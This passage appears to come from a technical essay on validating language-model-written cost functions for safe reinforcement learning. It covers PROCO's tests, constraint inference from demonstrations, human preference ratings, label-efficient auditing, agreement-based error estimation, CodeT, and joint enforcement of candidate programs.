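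A judge that is accurate but too slow for training can still be useful. Su and colleagues estimate that one GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 cents. At the low end of both ranges, judging each of the million steps in one of E2CFD's training runs would take about 12 days and cost $10,000. A short program can check every step almost for free, while the slower judge reviews a few recordings of each finished policy.

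The third reply is to have people audit the judge. This requires some human labels, but far fewer than reviewing every policy would. Checking the states where the judge and the candidate disagree will show which of them was wrong, but it will miss any errors they share. Some of the audited states must therefore be ones that both passed as permitted, preferably from recordings of the policy that the search is about to choose.

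## How far do known-safe data, a few violations and human judgements go?

If people must label some states to audit a language-model judge, they could also use those labels to test the cost functions themselves. PROCO, which Xue and colleagues published in May 2026, does this with a log of permitted states and up to 100 known violations. Recordings of experts who obey the rule and people's judgements about which of two policies behaves better can also help. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in which faulty cost functions they expose.

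### PROCO's two tests

PROCO trains a robot entirely from recorded data. A language model receives the rule, a description of the sensors and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the rule requires. It writes one cost function, which then has to pass two tests:

1. It must flag all of the known violations.
2. It must flag between 10% and 30% of the states in the known-safe log.

If the program fails, PROCO gives the language model the figure that was out of range, and the model rewrites the program. After ten failed attempts, PROCO keeps the program that caught the most violations and came closest to the required band, even if that program failed both tests.

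Unlike Eureka's loop, this one trains a policy only after choosing a program. In a timing test by Xue and colleagues, ten rounds of rewriting took about 12 minutes, while training the policy took nearly two hours. Task return also does not influence the choice, so the search does not favour permissive programs the way ranking by return does.

In the second test, every flag on a permitted state is a false alarm, but Xue and colleagues want some false alarms because of *infeasible* states, in which the robot has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid doing so. PROCO finds these states by predicting what happens next with a learned model of the robot's motion, and the model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. A cost function with a safety margin flags the danger earlier, so the model has fewer steps to predict.

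In the Push2 task, a robot pushes a box among hazards and pillars. The rule forbids coming within 0.3 m of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model needed three attempts.

| Version | Flags a hazard within | Flags a pillar within | Known-safe states flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.45 m | 2% | Too permissive |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 0.75 m | 40% | Too strict |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.6 m | 10–30% | Accepted |

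The first version failed because it was the closest of the three to the written rule. A program that matched the rule perfectly would flag none of the known-safe states, so it would always fail the second test.

The known violations were more useful in Walker2d, where the walking robot's sensors can miss moments of excess speed. The programs with 5% and 10% margins failed the first test because they caught only 98 and 99 of the 100 violations. The third version used a 15% margin, so it flagged any speed from about 1.99 upwards. The search ended there, presumably because this version caught all 100. The language model could not have worked out how large the margin had to be from the rule or the sensor description.

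### What PROCO achieved

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning safe policies from recorded data, and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. With FISOR, the number of safe tasks rose from 0 to 15 and the average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60. The number of safe tasks rose from 1 to 12 with CAPS and from 2 to 8 with LSPC.

These costs are scaled so that 1 means a total cost of 10 per episode, and a task counts as safe if its average is 1 or less. A "safe" policy may therefore break the rule several times per episode, although the stated aim was never to break it.

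The gain in safety also came with a large loss of reward. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data, FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. In 7 of the 15 safe tasks the reward was below 0.10, and in one of these the robot earned less than the worst recorded trajectory. Some of these robots probably stay safe by hardly attempting the task, much like the robot trained on candidate D in the hazard example.

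PROCO did not help everywhere. On Walker2d, LSPC and CAPS were safe without it and became unsafe when Xue and colleagues added it.

They also removed parts of PROCO to see what each contributed. All the versions below use FISOR.

| Version | Average cost | Average reward | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR alone | 10.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| PROCO without the two tests | 1.45 | 0.15 | 8 |
| PROCO without the instruction to be cautious | 1.51 | 0.17 | 10 |
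| Full PROCO | 0.60 | 0.14 | 15 |

Most of the improvement came from simply having a cost function written from the rule. This is unsurprising, because FISOR alone had only a log without violations to indicate what was forbidden. The two tests then reduced the remaining cost by more than half. Xue and colleagues removed both tests together, so the separate effects of the 100 violations and the flag-rate band are unknown.

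### What the flag-rate band measures

The experiment relied on more labels than it appears to. Xue and colleagues built the known-safe log by deleting all the unsafe data from a benchmark dataset, and they kept 100 unsafe samples for the first test. Both steps used the simulator's true cost. Outside a simulator, someone would have to certify the whole log as safe and find the violations.

Deleting violations from a dataset leaves the states just before them, so the log contains many near misses. A log from a cautious operator might contain hardly any, which would change the result of the second test. Suppose we apply that test to the four candidates from the hazard example, using a log of 1,000 permitted states. A, B and C flag nothing, because none flags a state beyond 0.3 m. D flags every state between 0.3 m and 0.6 m, so its result depends on how often the robot was in that range.

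| Where the robot drove | States from 0.3 m to 0.6 m | D's flag rate | Result for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 40 | 4% | Too permissive |
| Furnished room | 150 | 15% | Accepted |
| Narrow corridor | 450 | 45% | Too strict |

The same program gets all three verdicts, while the correct program, C, fails in every row. The band is a chosen setting that determines the size of the safety margin indirectly, through the places the robot happened to visit. It is not an estimate of how often the rule is broken, because the log was constructed to contain no violations. Xue and colleagues used one band for all their tasks, and their sensitivity tests varied the language model, the prompt and the number of rewrites, but not the band.

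A margin may well help with training, but it makes the accepted program poorly suited to counting violations. Anyone who wants to do both would do better with two programs, one with the margin for training and one that follows the rule's wording for counting.

### How much 100 violations can show

If a candidate misses a fraction m of all violations, the chance that it catches all n independently sampled violations is (1 − m)^n. With m = 3% and n = 100, this is just under 5%. A candidate that catches all 100 therefore has a miss rate below about 3%, at 95% confidence. For any n, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

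| Violations sampled, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A similar calculation for the first two Walker2d programs gives limits of 6.2% and 4.7%. The sample alone is barely enough to distinguish these programs from one that missed none. A better reason to prefer the wider margin is that it flags everything the narrower ones do, so it can't miss more.

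The 3% figure assumes that nobody has adjusted the program to fit the sample, which is no longer true once the language model has rewritten it in response to the same 100 violations. It also assumes that the violations are independent. If the 100 unsafe steps came from only five incidents, with about 20 nearly identical steps in each, they would provide little more evidence than five independent violations, and the limit would be about 45%.

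The most important assumption is that the sample resembles the violations that matter. Suppose all 100 sampled violations came from collisions, with the robot less than 0.1 m from the hazard. Candidate B flags every one of them and passes. The robot trained on B then drives past hazards at 0.2 m, which is also a violation but one that B never flags. B's miss rate would be zero on the sample and 100% on its own robot's violations. Thind and colleagues found the same kind of gap between random inputs and an optimiser's solutions.

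Even so, the first few violations are very valuable. A single violation at any distance eliminates candidate A, and one between 0.1 m and 0.3 m also eliminates B. For a rule about position, an operator can collect a violation without an accident by placing the robot stationary 0.2 m from a hazard, recording the sensor readings and labelling them as a violation. Violations of rules about speed or force are harder to collect because someone has to make the robot exceed the limit, at least in a simulator.

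### What a log of safe states can identify

A known-safe state can reveal only false alarms. A candidate that does not flag it may be correct, or may never flag anything. Candidate A gets a perfect score on any such check. Rejecting programs for false alarms therefore has the same bias as ranking them by task return, because both count against strict programs and never against permissive ones. PROCO's lower limit of 10% works in the opposite direction, but it is a hand-chosen value.

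A safe log also can't show where the forbidden region begins. If the recorded robot never came closer than 0.45 m to a hazard, the log is consistent with a limit of 0.3 m, a limit of 0.1 m or no limit. It is equally consistent with a rule that forbids every state missing from the log.

The choice among these depends on why the robot stayed away. If it had nothing to gain by going closer to the hazard, the states it never visited are weak evidence of a prohibition. But if a shorter route ran through those states and an expert who wanted to arrive quickly never took it, something probably ruled it out.

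### Forgone reward as evidence

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the task reward is known and that an expert chooses trajectories with higher returns more often. The probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = e^(β·R(ξ)) / Z

R(ξ) is the trajectory's return, and β measures how closely the expert pursues reward. Z is the sum of e^(β·R) over all trajectories the constraint allows, and a forbidden trajectory has probability zero. A stricter constraint leaves fewer terms in Z, which makes every remaining trajectory more probable. The demonstrations are therefore most likely under the constraint that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the expert did.

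The four routes past a hazard show how this works. The direct route had a return of 10, the closer pass 8, the detour 6 and standing still 0. Suppose somebody records an expert taking the detour. The table gives the probability of that choice under each candidate, for a determined expert (β = 1) and a careless one (β = 0.1).

| Candidate | Routes it allows | Probability of the detour, β = 1 | Probability of the detour, β = 0.1 |
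|---|---|---|---|
| A | All four | 1.6% | 23% |
| B | Closer pass, detour, standing still | 12% | 36% |
| C | Detour, standing still | 99.8% | 65% |
| D | Standing still | 0% | 0% |

Ranking by task return put A first, then B, then C. The demonstration reverses that order and eliminates D. If all four candidates start out equally likely, one detour by the determined expert makes C about 8 times as likely as B and 63 times as likely as A. The careless expert's detours are much weaker evidence, and it takes four of them before C is ten times as likely as B.

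Scobee and Sastry point out that if this method may consider any set of forbidden states and actions, the best fit is always to forbid everything the expert did not do. One remedy they suggest is to consider only a library of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise large constraint sets, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the method with such a penalty.

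In their experiments, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the match with the demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same formulation.

A language model could provide the library by writing a dozen cost functions, each based on a different reading of the rule. The demonstrations would then be used to rank them. With so few options, all derived from the rule's wording, the search could not simply forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. Neither Scobee and Sastry nor Xue and colleagues tried this combination.

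The method has worked on a small scale. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into one-foot squares. They first learned the walkers' reward from walks across the empty floor. The method then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, although it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three clear ones. In a simulated grid, it failed to find a forbidden diagonal move, because an expert would almost never want to make that move even if it were allowed.

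Demonstrations leave some errors undetected. In the hazard example, any limit above 0.2 m and up to 0.45 m forbids the closer pass and allows the detour, so all these limits are equally consistent with the expert's choice. The expert may also have kept away out of habit or because of some other rule. If the expert cares about comfort and the assumed reward counts only speed, the method will wrongly treat that preference as a prohibition.

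Violations in the demonstrations are a more serious problem. One recorded pass at 0.2 m gives the correct program a probability of zero, which leaves only A and B. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs violation-free demonstrations and may otherwise learn a less restrictive constraint. The log therefore needs the same certification as PROCO's.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, learn a reward and a set of constraints from both good and bad demonstrations. They report fewer violations when the danger zones in a text-based navigation task moved. Bad demonstrations remove much of the ambiguity, but they are a form of violation label. Some text games provide these labels automatically, because drinking poison ends the game, but a robot that passes too close to a hazard keeps going and nothing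 marks the violation.

### Asking people which behaviour is better

People can also judge the finished policies. In REvolve, the reward search by Hazra and Sygkounas, evaluators watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the one they prefer. Every policy starts with an Elo rating of 1500. For policies A and B with ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

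After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and E_A. Beating an equally rated policy therefore adds 16 points. The evaluators also tick boxes to show which aspects of the behaviour were good or needed work, and the language model is given this feedback when it revises the reward.

In a simulated driving task, a new group of evaluators compared the final policies. The policy from the search guided by people was rated 1575, close to a human driver's 1586. The same search guided by an automatic score, which included collisions, speed and distance, produced a policy rated 1529. The 46-point gap means that people would prefer the human-guided policy about 57% of the time. This advantage is modest, and Hazra and Sygkounas ran each search with only two random seeds.

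Human preferences can favor safer behavior even when it earns less task return. In Eureka's test with a running humanoid, most viewers preferred the slower gait, which was also safer and more stable. But a preference does not show whether a policy broke a rule. If two policies both drive too close to hazards, one still wins the comparison and gains points. Its rating does not indicate its true cost, and no rating corresponds to a budget of zero. Viewers may also prefer the robot that passes at 0.2 m, because it arrives sooner and nothing visibly goes wrong.

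Comparing pairs also takes considerable effort. Hazra and Sygkounas had ten evaluators judge 20 pairs each in every generation, which comes to 1,400 comparisons over seven generations, or roughly 27 hours of video. For a prohibition, it would be more useful to ask the same people whether the robot came within 0.3 m of a hazard in each clip. Their answers would be violation labels, and a search needs far fewer of them if the clips and states are chosen well.

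### Choosing which states to label

Labelling a state can change the ranking of the candidates only if they disagree about that state. Suppose a recording of 10,000 states has the following distribution.

| Distance to the hazard | States | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer than 0.1 m | 20 | B, C, D |
| 0.1 m up to 0.3 m | 60 | C, D |
| 0.3 m up to 0.6 m | 120 | D |
| 0.6 m or more | 9,800 | None |

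If a person labels states at random, 98% of the labels will go to states where all four programs agree. Singling out C takes only two labels. A violation between 0.1 m and 0.3 m eliminates A and B, and a permitted state between 0.3 m and 0.6 m eliminates D. Random labelling would need about 194 labels on average to find both, but running all four candidates on the recording can identify the two states immediately.

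The best state to label is the one that divides the remaining candidates most evenly. If 16 candidates differ only in their distance threshold, and the recording contains states between all the thresholds, four labels are enough, because each one halves the list. Candidates that differ in more complicated ways may not divide as evenly, but every label on a disputed state still eliminates at least one. Fifteen labels are therefore always enough to reduce 16 candidates to those that classify every recorded state the same way.

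This efficiency makes each label more influential, so a single wrong answer can eliminate the correct program. If a person mislabels 5% of disputed states, a majority vote of three such people with independent errors would be wrong 0.7% of the time. Disputed states often lie near the limit, where they are hardest for people to judge, so it is better to use measurements instead of human judgements where possible.

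The recording also has to contain disputed states, and a cautious robot's log may have none. Training a policy on each candidate and running the policies in a simulator can find such states. In the hazard example, this would add the direct route and the closer pass to the recording. Disputes about these routes are the most worth settling because they involve errors that raise task return.

As in an audit of a language-model judge, people should label some of the final policy's behaviour on which all the candidates agree, in case they share a mistake. Labelling whole episodes is better here than labelling single states. If 100 randomly chosen states contain no violation, up to 3% of the policy's steps may still break the rule, or 30 steps in an episode of 1,000. If people watch 100 complete episodes and see no violation, at most about 3% of episodes contain one that they would have noticed.

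## What can several candidates reveal together, and should they be enforced jointly?

Comparing candidates shows which states are worth labelling. The pattern of agreements and disagreements between candidates is also evidence about their accuracy, and it takes almost no work to collect. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used such patterns to estimate how often observers and diagnostic tests are wrong when nobody knows the right answers. The same methods could be used to estimate each cost function's miss rate without any violation labels. Another approach is to enforce several candidates at once instead of choosing one.

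### Seven frequencies for seven unknowns

Suppose three cost functions, X, Y and Z, judge every state in the same recording. Each state gets one of eight patterns of flags, from none to all three. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so seven of them can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: the share of states that break the rule, plus a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each cost function. Lewis and Torgerson set out this count for medical tests in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (2012) and credit the underlying rules to Hui and Walter (1980).

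The method assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, given whether a state is truly a violation. Among real violations, Y must be no more likely to miss the states X missed than the states X caught, and the same must hold for false alarms among permitted states.

Two programs on one recording give only three free frequencies, which are too few to estimate five unknowns. Hui and Walter solved this by adding a second population in which the disease is more or less common, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains that, in general, R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations.

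For cost functions, the second population could be a recording of a more reckless robot. But each program's error rates would have to be the same in both recordings, which is doubtful. Candidate B's miss rate, for example, depends on where the robot drives. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a language-model judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads.

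### A worked case

The following counts come from an invented recording of 10,000 states.

| Flagged by | States |
|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 1,016 |
| X and Y only | 464 |
| X and Z only | 324 |
| Y and Z only | 264 |
| X only | 396 |
| Y only | 656 |
| Z only | 1,396 |
| None | 5,484 |

Four steps recover the error rates:

1. **Find the excess agreement.** X flags 22% of the states and Y flags 24%. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.22 × 0.24 = 5.28% of states. They actually both flag 14.8%, so the excess is 0.0952. The excess is 0.068 for X and Z, and 0.056 for Y and Z.
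2. **Relate the excess to accuracy.** Let θ be the share of states that break the rule, and let d be 1 minus a program's miss rate minus its false-alarm rate. If errors are independent, the excess for X and Y equals θ(1 − θ) · d_X · d_Y, and the other pairs follow the same formula.
3. **Solve for θ.** For each state, subtract each program's flag rate from its verdict (1 or 0) and multiply the three results. The average over all states is T = 0.02856. Dividing T² by the product of the three excesses gives 2.25, which must equal (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ)). The solutions are θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8.
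4. **Solve for each program.** With θ = 0.2, the excesses give d_X = 0.85. X's false-alarm rate is its flag rate minus θ · d_X, or 0.22 − 0.17 = 5%, and its miss rate is 1 − 0.85 − 0.05 = 10%. The same steps give Y a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%, and Z rates of 20% and 30%.

These are exactly the rates used to construct the counts. The other solution, θ = 0.8, would mean that 80% of states break the rule and every program gives mostly wrong verdicts. The counts fit both solutions equally well. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies a similar method to an automated reader of pathology slides, notes that votes alone leave this ambiguity and uses other evidence to remove it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote. For cost functions, it seems reasonable to assume that the programs are right more often than wrong.

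Real counts are noisy, and there may be more than three programs. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method handles both by repeating two steps. One step uses the current error rates to estimate how likely each item is to be positive, and the other uses those probabilities to update the error rates and the overall share of positives. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) describes these steps for a set of predictive models.

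Precise estimates can take a lot of data. In simulations of two tests on two populations, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that estimating a detection rate of 70% to within five percentage points took about 50,000 samples. A robot can record that many states quickly, but consecutive states are not independent samples.

### What happens when the errors are shared

Suppose the rule is "stay at least 0.3 m from a hazard and do not touch a vase", and all three programs check the hazards correctly but omit the vases. In a recording of 10,000 states, 80 are too close to a hazard and another 40 involve touching a vase. All three programs flag only the 80 states that are too close to a hazard. The method estimates that 0.8% of states break the rule and that every program has a miss rate of zero. The true miss rate is 40 out of 120, or 33%.

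More recordings would not help, because the flags would be the same if the rule had never mentioned vases. If the programs also made independent errors about hazards, the method could estimate those errors correctly, but it would still count every touched vase as permitted.

The equations also fail, less obviously, for programs that differ only in a distance threshold. In the earlier recording of 10,000 states, B flagged 20, C flagged the same 20 and 60 more, and D flagged all of those and another 120. Solving the equations for B, C and D gives C a perfect score, but this is correct only by luck, because the middle program gets a perfect score whenever three are nested like this. If the middle program is taken as the truth, the laxer one makes only misses and the stricter one makes only false alarms, so their errors never coincide and the independence assumption holds exactly. Replacing D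 with a program whose limit is 0.08 m would put B in the middle and give it the perfect score instead.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without the independence assumption, if a panel of language models can share errors in any way, its answers are consistent with every share of positive items from 0 to 1. This is because the models might produce the same distribution of answers for positive and negative items, in which case their answers carry no information about the truth. Assuming that positive items tend to attract at least as many positive answers as negative items do doesn't help, because the two distributions could still be equal.

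They recover useful limits by adding error rates measured elsewhere. If a program flags a share w of the states, catches at least a share a of the violations and correctly passes at least a share b of the permitted states, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

For example, C flags 0.8% of the recording. Suppose labelled samples show that it catches at least 97% of violations and passes at least 99.5% of permitted states. Then between 0.30% and 0.82% of the recorded states break the rule, however the programs' errors are related. The 97% and 99.5% figures must come from labels and hold for this recording.

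Medical testing also shows how much the independence assumption matters. In Lewis and Torgerson's example with three tests, the estimated prevalence was 18.3% when they assumed independence and 36.2% when they allowed two of the tests to be correlated among diseased subjects. They also cite a rare comparison with known diagnoses, in which a model based on three imperfect tests estimated a prevalence of 42% when the true prevalence was 54%. The model also overestimated the tests' accuracy, which for a cost function would be more dangerous than underestimating it.

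### Tests for shared errors

Adding a term for the correlation between two programs relaxes the independence assumption, but each term is another unknown, so estimating it requires more programs or populations. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a statistical model of the dependence between language-model judges, because methods that assume independence count the same evidence more than once.

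With four programs, the independence assumption can also be tested by solving the three-program equations for each of the four possible trios. If the errors are independent, the answers should match. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses this check to detect dependent classifiers without knowing any correct answers. The check would also work on the nested thresholds. With limits of 0.08 m, 0.1 m, 0.3 m and 0.6 m, the two trios with B in the middle give an estimate that 0.2% of states break the rule, while the two with C in the middle give 0.8%. The mismatch shows that the errors are dependent, but not which estimate is better. However, if all four programs had omitted the vases, all four trios could give the same wrong answer.

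Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, rejects trios of classifiers whose equations give impossible or inconsistent results. The estimates from the remaining trios are sometimes accurate to about 1%, but he shows that slightly correlated errors can escape the check. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) achieved near-independence by deliberately training each classifier on different data and different features. Sixteen answers from one language model to one prompt have almost none of this separation.

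A more modest method makes no assumption about how errors are related. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) checks whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet a required standard. In his small example, two judges compared 25 pairs of answers and disagreed so much that no key could make both more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict.

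The same logic applies to C and D. Suppose each program must miss at most 10% of violations and raise false alarms on at most 1% of permitted states. If C meets this standard, at most 8 of the 120 states that only D flags can be violations, because C flags only 80 states. The other 112 or more are then false alarms by D, which is over 1% of a 10,000-state recording. At least one program therefore fails the standard, whatever the rule is. This check is never wrong when it reports a failure, but it can't identify the faulty program or detect an error when the programs agree on a wrong answer.

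### CodeT and agreement with generated tests

Programmers face a related problem when a language model writes many solutions to one task and nobody has written tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the same model write the tests as well. Each test is an input with an expected output. CodeT runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. It then scores each group by

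number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass

and returns any solution from the group with the highest score. In their small example, two solutions that pass three tests score 6 and beat a single solution that passes four.

CodeT assumes that wrong solutions are usually wrong in different ways, so a large group that passes many tests is probably correct. With the models of the time, it raised the best model's success rate with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Grouping solutions by their outputs alone, without the expected results, reached 55.1%. On very hard competition problems, CodeT raised the rate only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

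Chen and colleagues also studied the failures of one of the weaker models. On 53 of the 164 problems, the model had written a correct solution but CodeT did not rank it first. They attribute about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem description. In one case, which they blame on ambiguous wording, the task was to add the first and last values in a list, but four programs that added every value outranked three that correctly added only those two.

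Three papers from 2026 build on this approach. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* groups programs by symbolic equivalence and uses CodeT as a baseline. *DuET* predicts a test's correct output by a weighted vote between running generated code and having a language model work through pseudocode. *Consistency Meets Verification* uses CodeT's agreement step to discard bad tests rather than to choose a solution. All three still rely on material generated by language models, so a misreading that affects most of it can survive.

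For a cost function, a test would be a state with an expected verdict. Suppose that nine of 16 candidates share B's limit of 0.1 m and seven share C's limit of 0.3 m. The model writes 20 correct tests, five of them at distances between the two limits. The C group passes all 20 and scores 7 × 20 = 140, while the B group passes 15 and scores 9 × 15 = 135. With ten copies of B and six of C, the B group would win by 150 to 120. If the model instead made the same mistake as B on those five tests, the B group would win easily with either split.

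### Scoring each policy with the other candidates

CodeT compares programs on inputs chosen in advance, but a faulty cost function does the most damage in the states that a policy trained on it learns to reach. Cross-scoring addresses this by training a policy on each candidate, running that policy, and scoring its trajectories with all the other candidates. No published work appears to choose cost code this way, so the following is only an illustration.

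Let votes(k) be the number of other candidates that put policy π_k over the budget d. The rule is then:

choose k to maximise J_R(π_k) subject to votes(k) < (K − 1) / 2

This picks the highest-return policy that fewer than half of the other candidates flag. It gives these results for the four routes past a hazard.

| Policy trained on | Behaviour | Task return | Flagged by | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
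| A | Direct route | 10 | B, C, D | 3 of 3 |
| B | Closer pass | 8 | C, D | 2 of 3 |
| C | Detour | 6 | D | 1 of 3 |
| D | Standing still | 0 | none | 0 of 3 |

Only the last two policies qualify, and C's has the higher return, so the rule selects C, the correct program. It rejects D based on task return, and A and B based on the other candidates' classifications.

The result depends on which candidates happen to be in the set. If the language model writes one extra copy of B, four other programs judge B's policy, and only C and D flag it. The strict rule still rejects the policy, but a rule that required a clear majority to reject would accept it. With two extra copies of B, only two of the five other programs flag the policy, so it qualifies and wins with a return of 8. Extra copies of D cause the opposite problem. With two of them, three of the five other programs flag the detour, so only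 the robot that stands still qualifies.

When candidates differ only in their thresholds, cross-scoring favours those near the middle, much as the three-program equations do. C wins in the table because two candidates are laxer and one is stricter. If D were replaced with a program whose limit is 0.08 m, the closer pass would win, since only C would flag it. This limitation applies to any method based on returns and the candidates' own costs. Cross-scoring also assumes that most candidates are roughly right, and it fails when they aren't.

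One could remove duplicates by counting programs that classify every recorded state identically as one. This would remove exact copies of B but not variants that use limits of 0.1 m and 0.11 m. It would also give a rare misreading as much weight as a reading that most of the programs share.

A more gradual approach discounts agreement between programs whose errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) score language-model judges this way in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Two agreeing judges score √2 if their errors are independent, but 1, the same as a single judge, if they always err together. Measuring the correlation between errors requires trusted labels, however.

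The best support for cross-scoring comes from research on *reward models*, neural networks trained on people's preferences to score a language model's answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models, at several sizes, for each of three tasks. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored its choices with the others. Reward models built from a different initial training run rated these answers much lower than the model that had picked them.

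Checking optimised behaviour seems to expose disagreements that would not show up in a random recording. However, reward models that shared initial training with the model making the choices also overrated those choices. If one language model writes several cost functions, each may likewise assign too low a cost to policies optimised under the others.

### Enforcing several candidates at once

If no candidate is clearly best, training could use them all. The strictest way to combine them is to flag a state whenever any candidate flags it. If K candidates each have a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, and their errors are independent, then

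combined miss rate = m^K

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^K

A majority vote is less strict, and requiring every candidate to flag a state is the least strict. The table below uses three candidates with m = 10% and f = 5%. In the last two columns, all three candidates share half of their errors, and the rest are independent.

| A state is flagged if | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
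|---|---|---|---|---|
| one program alone flags it | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| any of three flags it | 0.1% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| at least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| all three flag it | 27.1% | 0.01% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

If errors are independent, flagging a state whenever any program votes to flag it almost eliminates misses. With shared errors, the miss rate can't fall below 5%, however many programs are used. But false alarms keep rising as programs are added. With 16 programs, they would affect 56% of permitted states if errors were independent and 36% if half were shared. If all the errors were shared, every rule in the table would give the same results as a single program.

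Real panels have such a floor. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine language-model judges were wrong on about 5% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The floor matters more in training than one might expect from the percentage, because training steers the robot toward misses that increase its reward.

In the route example, the number of votes required to flag a state determines what the robot does.

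| Votes needed out of four | Routes flagged | Resulting behaviour | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct route, closer pass, detour | Standing still | 0 |
| 2 | Direct route, closer pass | Detour | 6 |
| 3 | Direct route | Closer pass | 8 |
| 4 | none | Direct route | 10 |

If one vote is enough, the joint rule flags exactly what D flags, because D flags everything the others do. If all four votes are needed, the rule flags nothing, because A never flags anything. Joint enforcement therefore doesn't avoid the selection problem, since someone still has to choose the number of votes instead of a program. Choosing that number by task return would again end with the direct route.

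A safer approach is to choose the lowest acceptable return before training, then use the strictest vote that achieves it. The robot would take the detour with a minimum of 5 but pass too close to the hazard with a minimum of 7, so setting the minimum requires a realistic idea of what the task allows.

### When no policy is left

Flagging a state on any vote can also leave no permitted behaviour. Suppose the rule is "keep to the left half of the corridor" and one candidate has the sign of a coordinate reversed. The correct program flags every state on the right, and the faulty one flags every state on the left. The robot could complete its task under either program alone, but together they forbid the whole corridor. A single program can have the same effect if the robot starts inside its margin. For example, D flags the first state when the robot starts 0.5 m from a hazard, so no policy can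 meet a budget of zero.

The location of false alarms therefore matters more than their rate. A robot can drive around scattered false alarms, but a narrow band of them across the only doorway makes the task impossible.

When the budget is above zero, a policy can satisfy a separate constraint for each candidate and still exceed the same budget on their combined cost. Suppose three candidates each flag 20 steps of a policy's trajectory, with no overlap. Each candidate's cost is 20, but the combined cost, which counts every step flagged by at least one candidate, is 60. Three separate constraints with a budget of 25 each would allow this policy. The combined cost can never exceed the sum of the individual costs, so a policy is certain to stay within a combined budget d if each of the K candidates gives it a cost of at most d / K.

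If training can't meet the combined budget, there may be no policy that meets it, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find one. Dropping the strictest candidate and retraining would often solve the practical problem, but it is also a mild form of selection by return.

### Evidence from uncertain rewards

Combining candidates is a form of hedging, and researchers have studied similar ideas for reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward the designer wants. It infers a probability for each possible true reward, then plans cautiously wherever those rewards disagree. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for each trajectory. The worst-case rule for states is close to flagging a state whenever any candidate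 flags it.

The inference depends on the assumption, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that a designer is likely to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose a designer tests a hazard cost function in a room without vases. The robot behaves well whether or not the true rule protects vases, so the test cannot show whether it does. In a new room that contains vases, a cautious robot would avoid them.

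This could protect against a clause that every candidate omitted, which no vote among the candidates can do. But someone must include "vases are forbidden" among the possible rules, and a robot that treats everything unfamiliar as forbidden may achieve very little. The inference is also weaker for machine-written cost functions. If a designer watches a robot knock over a vase and keeps the program anyway, that is evidence that vases don't matter. In a search without labels, nobody has watched the robot, so the program's existence is much weaker evidence about the true rule.

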